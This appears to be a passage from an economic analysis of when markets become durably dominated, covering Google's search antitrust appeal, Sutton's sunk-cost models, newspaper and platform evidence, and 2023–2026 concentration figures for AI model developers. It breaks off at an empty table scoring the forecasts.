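Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies, including data sharing. The government and the states appealed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In its main brief in May, Google argued that it had won "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The experiment gives that argument some support, since most people preferred Google even after trying Bing, but it also supports the government's claim that buying defaults kept people from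 trying anything else.

The states want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default. Otherwise, they wrote, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the liability ruling and the remedy could still change.

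### The forecast that AI chat would help Bing

Microsoft added an AI chat assistant to Bing in February 2023, months before Google put similar features into its own search engine. Many commentators expected Bing to take users from Google. *Market or Markets?* reported in 2024 that this did not appear to be happening. StatCounter put Google's share of web search worldwide at about 90% that year, compared with 92% in 2023. Even if Bing had gained both percentage points, the change would have been far smaller than the forecasts implied.

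The forecast was wrong about Bing, at least over the first two years. Bing had a head start, but Google had matched the feature by May 2023, and most people never saw Bing's version because Google was their default. The later experiment suggests that a better feature would win few users who never tried it.

Chatbots outside search engines are a different kind of competitor. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in the remedy hearings that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time the month before, and attributed the fall to people using AI. Google answered that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true, since people can search Google through its app as well as Safari.

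StatCounter's market share figures compare Google only with other search engines, so they can't show whether chatbots are eroding its position. StatCounter counts the visits that search engines send to websites, which means it usually misses a question that someone puts to ChatGPT instead of Google. If half of all searches moved to chatbots, Google could still have 90% of what remained. Judge Mehta took the possibility of such a shift seriously enough to apply his limits on contracts to Google's AI apps as well as its search engine. A forecaster who wants to measure the shift should count the questions people ask on both search engines and chatbots.

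## Which signals came before durable dominance

Google's search engine clearly met the test for durable dominance, and Internet Explorer met it only on a lenient reading. Telephone service and mass media also ended up with fewer large firms than optimists expected, but no single company holds half of either today. A useful signal therefore has to help predict whether one firm will stay in front, as well as whether a market will have few firms. Economists have a precise theory of why few firms remain, but much weaker evidence about why leaders last.

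### How many firms a market can support

Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, on a product each year, so that a 10% price rise makes them buy about 9% less. Economists call this unit-elastic demand. Each firm pays a fixed cost, F, to enter the market and a marginal cost, c, for every unit it makes. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses its output, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price adjusts until everything sells.

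Now suppose there are N equal firms and the price is p. A firm that makes one more unit earns p on it, but the extra output pushes the price down on everything the firm already sells. With total spending fixed, that loss comes to p/N. The firm stops expanding when p − p/N equals c, so its margin on each unit is p/N. It therefore keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue as gross profit. Its revenue is S/N, which makes its gross profit S/N². New firms enter until this only just covers the fixed cost:

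S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) takes this formula from John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. If customers spend $100 million and entry costs $1 million, the market supports ten firms and has an HHI of 1,000. If spending rises to $400 million, the market supports 20 firms and the HHI falls to 500. The number of firms only doubles when spending quadruples because margins shrink from 10% to 5% as competitors arrive.

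The result depends on how hard firms compete on price. If two firms would always cut their prices to marginal cost, the second could never recover its entry cost, so the market would have one firm however large it grew. If firms colluded to keep a 20% margin, the $100 million market would support 20 firms instead of ten. Fierce price competition can therefore increase concentration. George Symeonidis, an economist at the University of Essex, found this pattern in British manufacturing. He also found that larger markets were less concentrated, except in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research.

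### When firms compete by spending on quality

Sutton explained those exceptions by arguing that firms in some industries choose how large their fixed costs will be. They spend on research, advertising or better content to attract customers, and cannot recover the money if they leave the industry. He called such spending an endogenous sunk cost.

In his model, customers buy whichever product offers the most quality for its price, and a firm that wants quality u must spend u to the power b. A high b means quality gets expensive quickly. Doubling quality multiplies the cost by 4 if b is 2 and by 16 if b is 4.

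Suppose N firms all offer the same quality and one of them raises its quality by 1%. In the model, its gross profit rises by 2(N − 1)²/N percent and its fixed cost rises by b percent. Because free entry has made gross profit equal to fixed cost, the firm gains whenever the first percentage is larger. With five firms and b equal to 4, a 1% improvement raises gross profit by 6.4% and cost by only 4%. Every firm therefore spends more, none ends up ahead of the others, and all of them lose money until some leave. With three firms the gain is only 2.7%, so firms trim their spending, profits appear and a newcomer has a reason to enter. The number of firms settles where the two percentages are equal:

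2(N − 1)²/N = b, which rearranges to N + 1/N − 2 = b/2

Market size, S, does not appear in the equation, so a market ten times as large has the same number of firms, each spending ten times as much.

| b | Cost of doubling quality | N | Firms that can cover their costs | HHI if they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.6 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.7 | 3 | 3,333 |
| 8 | 256 times | 5.8 | 5 | 2,000 |

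Ford and Stern work through a fuller version in which every firm also pays a basic entry cost. While the market is small, firms spend nothing extra on quality, and the number of firms grows with the market as the square-root formula implies. Past a certain market size, firms start to outspend one another on quality, and the number of firms slowly falls. In their example, it peaks at just over three and then declines towards 2.6.

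Customers still gain under these equations. In a market ten times the size at which the spending race begins, quality is about three times as high and the price is only about 10% higher. So when spending on quality causes high concentration in a growing market, that concentration is weak evidence that customers are worse off.

The model requires quality to come mainly from fixed costs. If better products cost much more per unit to make, a high-quality firm cannot match a low-quality firm's price, and both survive. The model also requires customers to agree broadly on what is better, since a small firm can survive by serving customers with unusual tastes. Finally, all the firms must be able to raise the money to compete on quality.

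Sutton treated the result as a minimum level of concentration, because mergers, network effects or an early start can leave a market with fewer firms than the equation gives. But for any b above 1, the model's equal firms each have less than half of the market. When companies race to outspend one another, the theory supports a forecast of a few survivors, but not of one dominant firm.

### Newspapers and restaurants

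Industries differ in so many ways that comparing them makes the effect of fixed costs hard to isolate. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2002) instead compares American cities of different sizes, using two industries in which firms improve quality in different ways. To improve quality, a newspaper hires more reporters, whose salaries do not depend on how many copies it sells. A restaurant buys better ingredients and employs more staff for each meal, so the cost of higher quality rises with the number of customers.

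| | Restaurants | Daily newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas compared | 316 | 283 |
| Average HHI | 162 | 6,922 |
| Extra firms in an area with twice the population | 99% | 43% |
| The same, after converting to equal-sized firms | 88% | 17% |

The number of restaurants rises almost exactly in proportion to population, but the number of newspapers rises much more slowly, and most of the extra ones are small suburban papers. The largest areas had roughly 20 dailies, yet the median HHI among the biggest tenth of areas was about 5,000, the same as for two equal firms. The largest paper's share of circulation was at least about 20% everywhere. When Berry and Waldfogel left out the suburban papers and looked at the 25 largest cities, it was at least about 50%. Only New York had three major city papers.

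Larger cities had better newspapers, but not many more of them. In an area with twice the population, the biggest newsroom had about 47% more staff and the longest paper about 22% more pages, after allowing for differences in income, education and age. Big-city papers also won more Pulitzer Prizes per journalist, though the prize may favour New York papers.

Larger areas offered a fuller range of restaurant quality. The 2002 draft counted 131 restaurants with four or five stars from the Mobil guide, 31 of them in New York, and the number per person was higher in larger areas. Berry and Waldfogel also compared local restaurants with chains, assuming that a chain is equally good everywhere. Chains such as California Pizza Kitchen tended to rank lower in popularity surveys in larger cities, which suggests that more local restaurants there were better than the chains. The published version (Berry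 and Waldfogel 2010) reports the same contrast between the two industries.

Newspapers behave much as Sutton's model implies. The comparison with restaurants is imperfect, though, because diners will not cross a city for an ordinary meal, and one kitchen could not feed them all if they did. These limits would keep restaurants unconcentrated even if their quality depended on fixed costs. The data also cover cities of different sizes at about the same time, so they don't show whether the leading paper in each city kept its place.

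### How long leaders last

Economists have argued for decades about whether market leaders usually last. Some follow the business historian Alfred Chandler, who thought leading firms had superior abilities and tended to stay in front. Others follow Joseph Schumpeter, who expected newcomers to displace them. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, pointed out that neither side had a benchmark for persistence, so writers could disagree about whether twenty years at the top was a long time.

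As a benchmark, he assumed that the gap between the top two firms changed at random each year, with no tendency to widen or close. Random changes take surprisingly long to reverse a lead, so luck alone can keep a firm ahead for decades. He then looked at 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries between 1974 and 1999, including beer, margarine and cash registers. Leading Japanese firms rarely merged, so it was easier to tell when one had overtaken another by selling more.

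Over 15 years, the runner-up overtook the leader in 11 of the 45 industries. Luck alone would have produced an average of 14.7, with a 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9, so leaders lasted slightly longer than they would have by luck, but the difference was within the range of chance. A separate test gave stronger evidence of lasting leadership. Sutton took 18 industries in which the top two firms had already swapped places or drawn level, and divided the remaining years in half. By luck alone, the pair would have crossed again in the later half in nine industries, but they did so in only five. In the published article of the same title, Sutton (2007) concluded that at least some industries had longer-lasting leaders than his benchmark implied.

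The same lead can be safe in one industry and fragile in another, depending on how much market shares move from year to year. Sutton found that the variance of a firm's yearly change in share grows in proportion to the share itself, which lets forecasters estimate the odds that a leader will be overtaken. In a hypothetical market where the leader has 40% and the runner-up has 20%, the runner-up has roughly a one-in-four chance of overtaking the leader within 15 years by luck alone if the leader's share typically moves by about four points a year. If it typically moves by eight points, the chance is more than one in two. Netscape's share of browser use fell from about 80% to 30% in four and a half years, so its early lead deserved very little weight.

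Sutton looked for features that explained which leaders lasted and found none that held across industries. Technology changed quickly in both cash registers and pocket calculators, but the lead changed in cash registers, while the top two calculator firms pulled away from their rivals. Margarine companies constantly launched new varieties, but market shares hardly moved because rivals copied every success. Japanese brewers competed on bottle and can designs in the late 1970s with almost no effect. In the 1980s, the fourth-largest brewer, Asahi, rose to second place after launching a dry beer that its rivals were slow to copy. Sutton thought the difference lay in what each company believed about its rivals' chances, which outsiders can rarely observe.

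American evidence suggests that leading firms became less likely to lose their position just as Sutton's data ended. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a firm in the top four of its industry by sales had dropped out four years later, and found that this had become much less common since 2000. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) put the overall rate at half its 2000 level. Among banks, it fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s. If each rate held steady, about 62% of leading banks would keep their place for 12 years at the 1990s rate, and about 73% at the 2010s rate.

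Bessen attributes the change to software that large firms develop for their own use. Walmart's systems manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stocks quickly to local demand, and a smaller chain cannot easily copy them. This resembles Sutton's spending race, since such software costs a great deal to build and little to use in one more store. De Ridder (2019), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, estimated a model of this kind on French and American company data and found it could account for falling business entry. Mergers do not seem to be the cause, since acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then held steady at about 0.6 a year, according to Kevin Michel's summary of Bessen's paper.

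A secure place in the top four is a much weaker achievement than durable dominance. The four largest American banks together held only 20% of the market in 2023, up from 14% in 1997. A top-four ranking also misses threats from outside the industry. As Bessen and colleagues acknowledge, the whole newspaper industry faced disruption during the same years. A newspaper could stay first in its city while its readers and advertisers left for the internet.

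### Why most platforms fail

Forecasts of a single winner usually rest on network effects, so the most relevant markets to study are those in which a company connects different groups of users. Michael Cusumano, Annabelle Gawer and David Yoffie call such a company a platform. Some platforms let other firms build products on top of them, as Windows does, and others arrange exchanges, as Uber does. In an article that BusinessDay reprinted, the three researchers compared 43 successful listed platform companies with 209 American platforms that had competed with them over 20 years and failed, so 83% of the platforms in the sample failed. The true rate is probably higher, because the sample misses start-ups that closed before anyone heard of them.

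Brian Eastwood reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management that most of the failed platforms lasted less than five years, and that failed browsers, ride-sharing services and marketplaces for businesses typically lasted less than three. Yoffie (2019) concluded in *The Business of Platforms* that failure is more likely than a winner-take-all outcome. A prediction that a particular company will win a new platform market is therefore probably wrong, even if the market ends up with one winner.

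The researchers blamed four common mistakes: charging the wrong group of users, failing to win trust, dismissing competitors and entering late. Sidecar offered shared rides before Uber and Lyft but raised much less money and grew cautiously, so it never attracted enough drivers and riders. In China, eBay had the dominant market share in the early 2000s but lost it to Alibaba, whose payment service held a buyer's money until the buyer was satisfied.

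These explanations are hard to use as signals, because the researchers identified the mistakes after the companies had failed and do not report how many of the 43 successful companies made the same ones. For example, Microsoft's phone software arrived years after Apple's and Google's and failed, but Google succeeded in search despite entering late, and Chrome succeeded despite appearing 13 years after Internet Explorer.

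Multihoming, the use of several competing services at once, helps explain why a network effect often fails to produce a single winner. Suppose 70 people in a town use messaging service A and 30 use service B. A newcomer can reach more than twice as many people by joining A. If 20 of A's users also install B, B reaches 50 people and A's advantage falls to 70 against 50. If all of them install it, B reaches everyone and A has no advantage. AOL's messaging service lost its near-monopoly in roughly this way, although the FCC had expected the network effect to protect it.

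The same pattern has held for much longer in video game consoles. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft sold their consoles close to cost and made their money from games. According to Eastwood, many customers responded by buying more than one console, so developers could afford to write games for more than one, and none of the three companies came to dominate. Personal computer operating systems also depend on a supply of programs, but few people buy two computers to run two systems, and Windows kept its lead. A forecaster can see this difference early by checking how many users already have more than one product.

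### Ten signals in four industries

Researchers and regulators have used at least ten signals to predict how the four industries would develop. In the table below, "yes" means the signal was visible at the time, and the rest of each entry describes what followed.

| Signal | Telephone service | Mass media | Browsers | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising outlays on quality | Yes, in the fibre boom. Several builders failed or sold out. | Yes, in city newspapers. Nearly all cities with a daily had only one. | Yes. Microsoft spent $100 million a year and won most users. | Yes, as the web grew. Google won, and Bing lost billions. |
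| Control of defaults | No. | No. | Yes, by 1996. Internet Explorer kept a majority until 2010. | Yes, by 2012. Google still had about 90% in 2024. |
| Licences or physical bottlenecks | Yes, local wires and spectrum. Bell companies bought AT&T and MCI. | Yes, broadcast licences. The three networks still lost most of their viewers. | Yes, slow telephone lines. Broadband removed the obstacle. | No. |
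| Switching costs | Low for long distance. AT&T fell from 100% to 60%. | Low. Viewers spread across many channels. | High on dial-up and low on broadband. Internet Explorer lost its lead after the change. | Seemed trivial. Few people switched. |
| User-data feedback | No. | Not before online media. | No. | Yes, by 2012. It had a small effect on the quality of results. |
| Early lead in share | Yes. AT&T had 70% of homes in 1997 and sold itself in 2005. | Yes. The three networks had 92% of viewing and lost it. | Yes. Netscape fell from 80% to 30%. | Yes. Yahoo led in 2000, and Google overtook it. |
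| Many entrants | Yes, over 100 long-distance firms. Bell companies ended up with the main networks. | Yes, 12,000 more outlets. The average HHI doubled. | Few at first. Firefox and Chrome later ended Internet Explorer's lead. | Yes, 19 engines in 2000. One took over 90%. |
| Falling prices | Yes. Mobile concentration rose anyway. | Broadcasts were already free. | Yes, free from 1995. One firm dominated. | Free throughout. One firm dominated. |
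| Large mergers | Yes. Three large mobile carriers remain, none with half the market. | Yes, AOL and Time Warner. They separated in 2009. | Yes, AOL and Netscape. Netscape kept losing users. | No. Google's purchase of Android later carried its lead to phones. |
| Openly licensed code | No. | No. | Yes, from 1998. It helped Firefox, and later Chrome's dominance. | Partly. Phone makers got Android free, and Google's search engine came with it. |

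In all four industries, the company with the largest early market share lost its lead, usually to one that forecasters had not considered the main threat. A lead was a better sign of durable dominance once it had lasted for years with little change, as Google's had by 2012.

The number of entrants was no better as a signal. Nineteen search engines and more than 100 long-distance companies looked like healthy competition, but new firms enter when a market is growing and nobody knows which product will win, and most of them may be about to fail. In mass media, the number of outlets and the concentration of ownership rose together.

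Prices fell or were zero both in markets that became dominated and in markets that did not. A price cut can come from cheaper technology, from rivals fighting for customers, or from a rich company giving its product away to protect another business, as Microsoft did. A forecaster cannot tell which of these is happening from the price alone, and also has to know who is losing money and how long they can afford to.

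Large mergers drew the most attention from regulators, and some raised concentration, particularly in telephone service, but they did not predict which companies would dominate. In both AOL's purchase of Netscape and its merger with Time Warner, one company was past its peak and the other could not revive it. Google gained more from its much smaller purchase of Android.

Open-source code lowered the cost of building a new browser, but it gave newcomers no way to reach customers and did not stop one firm from dominating.

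User-data feedback had only a small measured effect in search, but that is a single case, and the signal may still matter in other markets.

### What lasting leaders had in common

Heavy spending on quality was a better signal of how many firms would remain, as Sutton's theory would suggest, but it did not indicate which ones. AT&T spent heavily before selling itself to a Bell company, and Microsoft lost money on Bing without ever threatening Google.

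Control of the route by which people get the product separates the lasting leaders from the temporary ones more clearly. Six companies or products held a commanding share at some point:

| Leader | Who controlled the route to customers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T long distance | The Bell companies, which owned the local lines | Slow decline after 1984, sale in 2005 |
| Netscape Navigator | Microsoft and the internet providers | Lost its majority within about three years |
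| AOL's messaging service | Nobody, since anyone could install a rival | Fell from 100% to 58.5% in under four years |
| Internet Explorer | Microsoft, on computers but not on phones | Majority until 2010 |
| Google search | Google, through contracts on computers and phones | About 90% in 2024 |
| Chrome | Google, through its home page and Android | Majority since the mid-2010s |

The three products whose owners controlled the route to users kept a majority for about ten years or more. Only Internet Explorer did not survive the move to phones, where Microsoft never controlled that route.

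AT&T is an awkward case because it kept its lead in long-distance service long after losing control of the local lines. Its starting lead was enormous and its customers left slowly, so it still had more than half of the residential market 13 years after losing its local companies in 1984. A forecaster who expected the loss to matter would have been right about the direction but too early by a decade or more.

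Internet Explorer is the clearest evidence that controlling distribution is not enough. Its share fell below half while Microsoft was still putting it on nearly every new Windows computer. In an article reprinted by BusinessDay, Cusumano and his co-authors blamed poor execution between 2004 and 2008, which let Firefox in, and weak innovation after that, which helped Chrome. Faster internet connections had also made it easy to download a rival. The Bing experiment suggested that people will put up with a default that is slightly worse than the alternative, but Internet Explorer had fallen far enough behind that users made the effort to switch.

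Forecasters therefore have to judge switching costs by what people do, as Microsoft's researchers did in 1997, rather than by how many taps switching takes, as the FTC's economists did in 2012.

Three signals together best predict that a leader will last: control of the main route to customers, a product that stays close to the best available, and a strong position on the route people will use next. The third is the hardest to observe. In 2012, a forecaster would have had to notice how quickly searches were moving to phones and ask who controlled the search box there.

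### Testing the result

Control of distribution did not predict the winner in web search. In 2000 Microsoft owned the leading browser, and its MSN site had the second-largest audience among search engines, so a forecaster relying on that signal would have picked Microsoft. Google won, and only later bought the default positions that protected its lead. Control of distribution is a better guide to who will keep a market than to who will first win it.

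Even as a guide to persistence, control of the default has only three supporting examples. Two of them belong to Google and are not independent, because Google's home page helped Chrome, so the evidence in effect comes from two companies. Selection bias is also a problem, since nobody has assembled a comparable list of markets in which a firm controlled the default and lost anyway.

The studies of many markets guard against this problem, but none of them recorded who controlled distribution. Sutton tracked the gap between first and second place, Bessen's group tracked membership of the top four, and the platform researchers tracked survival. Their results are still a useful starting point. In a majority of industries, a leader can stay ahead of its nearest rival for 15 years with no special advantage, so a lasting lead is only weak evidence for any signal that came before it.

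Hindsight may also have shaped the coding. The FTC's lawyers and economists studied the Android contracts in 2012 and disagreed about whether they mattered, though it is easy to call them decisive now. Some of the evidence was visible only to insiders. Microsoft's browser research became public through a lawsuit, and outsiders could not read the FTC's figures on phone searches until years later. In a fairer test, coders would rate each signal from documents written before a chosen date, with company names removed and without knowing what happened. If two coders often disagreed about a signal, it would be too vague to use.

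Courts and regulators also changed some outcomes. AT&T controlled the local lines until the government's lawsuit led to its break-up in 1984, and it might have kept most of the long-distance market much longer if it had won. The Microsoft settlement may likewise have helped rival browsers, and the government's opposition to T-Mobile's sale kept that company independent. Governments are most likely to act against firms whose dominance looks lasting, so the record probably understates how durable that dominance would have been without intervention.

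Google's appeal may provide a further test. If the court grants the states' request to ban payments for defaults and Google's share does not fall, forecasters should give less weight to default contracts. The test would be imperfect, because Apple and Mozilla could still choose Google without being paid.

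## Forecasts of AI concentration since 2023 and market shares in 2026

Foundation model developers sell access to consumers through chatbots such as ChatGPT and to businesses through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. API customers pay for each token, or short piece of text, that the model processes.

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, forecasters disagreed about who would control the AI market. Some predicted which firms could compete at all. Several years of sales and usage figures are now available to compare with these forecasts.

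### The forecasts of 2023

Luke Sernau's "no moat" memo circulated inside Google in early April 2023, a month before Patel and Ahmad published it. Fortune reported that Sernau worried less about OpenAI than about openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked to the public in early March. He reasoned that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Patel and Ahmad wrote in a note above the memo that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Sernau did not predict in the memo when open models would win.

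The same month, journalists described a pitch in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked investors for money to train much larger models. Anthropic expected models to begin automating large parts of the economy, and thought the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of training. It is unclear whether "anyone" included established rivals such as OpenAI or only newcomers.

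At an event in India in June 2023, the former Google executive Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how an Indian start-up might build a foundation model. According to Zee News, Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was start-ups' job to try anyway. In *Sam Altman isn’t totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation*, the novelist and columnist Bhagat (2023) says the question was about a start-up with around $10 million. Storyboard18 reported that when Altman returned to India in February 2025, he said people had taken the remark out of context, though he still thought that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive.

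In a 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek forecast a tendency towards natural monopoly only among the most capable models and expected intense competition among the rest. They based the monopoly forecast on the high cost of training and on economies of scope, the savings a firm makes by using one asset for many products. A single model can check code, edit text and plan a holiday, so its training cost is spread over several industries.

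When the Brookings paper was revised for a journal in April 2024, its summary no longer mentioned natural monopoly and predicted only a "tendency towards concentration". The market still looked close to a monopoly. In 2023 ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, had another 30%, and Google had 7%. These shares give an HHI of at least 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as competitors, and at least 69² + 7² = 4,810 if they count as one supplier.

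Competition authorities issued warnings rather than predictions. In June 2023 the FTC pointed to uneven control over data, talent and computing power, and in January 2024 it demanded information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles in September 2023 that included access to these inputs, fair dealing and a mix of open and closed models. Both agencies feared that large technology companies would use their control of the inputs to decide who could compete.

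### Oligopoly or utility

*Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article about a later version of Vipra and Korinek's work, reports that by October 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. Prices were so low that some leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models. The article compares this to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost.

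Even so, it warns that the market could tip towards monopoly or oligopoly in three ways. Users may get used to one system and stay with it. Better models may attract more users, whose data then improve the models. A leading developer may use its own AI to build the next generation faster than its rivals can. The history of web search strongly supports the first but only weakly supports the second, since Bing's records showed small gains from more data. The third has no counterpart in telephones, media, browsers or search, so the earlier record doesn't help in judging it.

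Executives meanwhile expected the industry to have only a few firms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he expected three or perhaps four, as in cloud computing. He thought that network effects create monopolies and that AI models mostly lack them, but that very high entry costs keep the number of firms small. In 2024 he had predicted that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

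A month after that interview, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued nearly the reverse. According to Grogan, training a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage, because open models have caught up and developers can gain more from cheaper work done after the main training run. He cites GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less computing in the main run than GPT-4.5. If he is right, models will become a commodity, and many suppliers will be able to run them as a basic service. The profits will go to companies that build applications on the models, and the model developers' valuations will not last.

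### Two indexes that moved in opposite directions

The longest series on concentration is in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), in which Du, an economist at Wuhan University, estimated the HHI for sales of model use from early 2023 to early 2026.

| First quarter of | HHI | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,558 | |
| 2024 | 3,215 | −1,343 |
| 2025 | 2,290 | −925 |
| 2026 | 2,086 | −204 |

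OpenAI's loss of share accounts for more than the whole fall in the index. Its share went from 65% to 34%, which cut its contribution from 65² = 4,225 points to 34² = 1,156. Rivals' growth offset part of this, raising their contribution from about 330 points to 930. One rival, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap open-weight models, went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The four largest firms still had a combined share of about 81%.

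Du calls the market moderately concentrated and concludes that it is correcting itself, making antitrust action less urgent. The "moderately concentrated" label depends on the 2,500-point threshold that US antitrust agencies abandoned in December 2023. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market was highly concentrated throughout.

Concentration rose in the other main series. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report on corporate AI by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, gives the three largest developers' shares of what businesses spend on model APIs:

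| | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| Total | 88% | 2,770 | 95% | 4,067 |

The missing firms barely affect the result. Even if a single company had all of the remaining 12% in 2025, it would have added only 144 points, and the remaining 5% in 2026 could add at most 25. Concentration in this market therefore rose by at least 1,100 points in a year, and probably by closer to 1,300.

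The two series give OpenAI similar shares, 34% in Du's and 31% in Menlo Ventures's, but differ on the other developers. Menlo Ventures gives Anthropic more than half of the market, whereas Du spreads the remaining 66% across many developers. Part of the reason is that Menlo Ventures counts only what businesses pay, and cheap models make up little of that total. Open models accounted for 19% of business use in 2026 but 4% of the spending, so customers paid more than five times as much per unit of use for closed models. A market can become less concentrated by use while becoming more concentrated by spending.

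The dates differ too, as Du's estimates stop in March 2026. Software agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had just begun to use more tokens than people on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in the year to September, and a series that ends in March misses much of that change. No single consistent series yet shows the first turn of Noam's cycle, in which newcomers bring concentration down and a shake-out then pushes it up. The figures look like that turn when read together, but joining two series with different definitions can produce a turn that neither contains.

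Both sources have weaknesses. Du had no transaction data and inferred the shares from proxies. Menlo Ventures profits from Anthropic's success, so its figures need an outside check, and company revenues provide a rough one. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion. That ratio of 1.7 to 1 is close to the 55 to 31 in the spending figures, although the revenues also include consumer subscriptions. Pejic, who writes about technology and finance, adds that Google sells much of its business AI inside its office software and cloud contracts, where it does not count as API spending. Google's true share is therefore probably higher than 9%, and the true HHI somewhat lower than 4,067.

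### ChatGPT's share of consumers

OpenAI's early lead was largest among consumers, and most measures show it shrinking fast. Fortune (2026) published app shares from the data firm Apptopia, and Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) covers visits to chatbot websites worldwide. Sensor Tower (2026) counts the people who use each assistant through an app or a website, and found that ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's figures for late May. Statcounter (2026) tracks the visits that chatbots send to other websites.

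| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Nearest rival | ChatGPT about a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps (Fortune) | January 2026 | 45.3% | Gemini, 25.2% | 69.1% |
| Visits to other websites (Statcounter) | April 2026 | under 77% | Gemini, 9% | over 84% |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | May 2026 | about 53% | Gemini, 27–28% | about 76% |
| People (Ubergizmo) | late May 2026 | 46.4% | Gemini, 27.7% | |

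ChatGPT's share of website visits fell because its visits stayed about level while the total grew by 70%, according to Similarweb. Gemini, Google's assistant, took most of the share that ChatGPT lost, helped by its place in Google's search engine and phones. Claude's share rose from 2% to nearly 9%. Ubergizmo also mentions a boycott of ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in March 2026, but most of the fall in app share came before that, according to Apptopia.

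One measure contradicts the others. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions on the websites and apps of six chatbots in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10%. Similarweb supplied the underlying data for both this estimate and the 53% figure.

Most of the gap arises because the session count includes apps, where ChatGPT has held its position better than on the web, and gives heavy users more weight. Suppose 100 people each open ChatGPT 16 times a month and half of them also open Gemini four times. ChatGPT has two-thirds of the users if each person counts once per service, but 89% of the sessions (1,600 of 1,800). ChatGPT's sessions also began growing again in July 2026, after the period covered by the other measures in the table, so it may have regained some share.

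The number of people who have tried a rival is useful for judging how easily users could leave ChatGPT, and sessions are useful for judging where they spend their time now. Similarweb's data give an HHI of about 3,650 for website visits and at least 6,560 for sessions. Both figures indicate high concentration, but ChatGPT has two growing rivals when measured by visits and is close to a monopoly when measured by sessions.

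### Which two firms?

Two accounts from the second half of 2026 say the leading group has shrunk to two companies, but they name different pairs. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news article from July, summarises a report by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the "no moat" memo. SemiAnalysis described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly because each was adding about the same amount of recurring revenue every month, and it ranked Google fifth.

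SemiAnalysis blamed Google's fall on a deal with Anthropic. Google had agreed to lease Anthropic up to a million of the AI chips it designs, with no clause allowing it to take them back, and then ran short of computing power for its own models. Several senior researchers left within weeks. SemiAnalysis added that Meta could overtake Google within six months if it kept up its spending.

Pejic, writing on 4 December, thinks the race is between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's stock market listing gave it access to public investors, which he considers decisive in a business where money buys better models. OpenAI was still private and had operating losses 24 times as large as Anthropic's in the latest quarter, so he doubts it could list at close to the value it wants. Google can pay for its models from its other businesses, and it owns the chips, the cloud service, and the phones and search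 pages through which people reach the models.

Which two firms lead depends on the measure. Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of API spending, up from 67% a year earlier. Among consumers, ChatGPT and Gemini lead with 74% of users. Pejic's pair leads in access to money, which is a better guide to the next few years than to current sales. The API market's HHI is also below 5,000, the minimum for an industry with only two firms.

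### Scoring the forecasts

In the table, "held" and "failed" are based on evidence up to early December 2026. A forecast with no date can hold for now, but it has no deadline by which it must come true.

| Forecast | Held so far | Failed so far | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|
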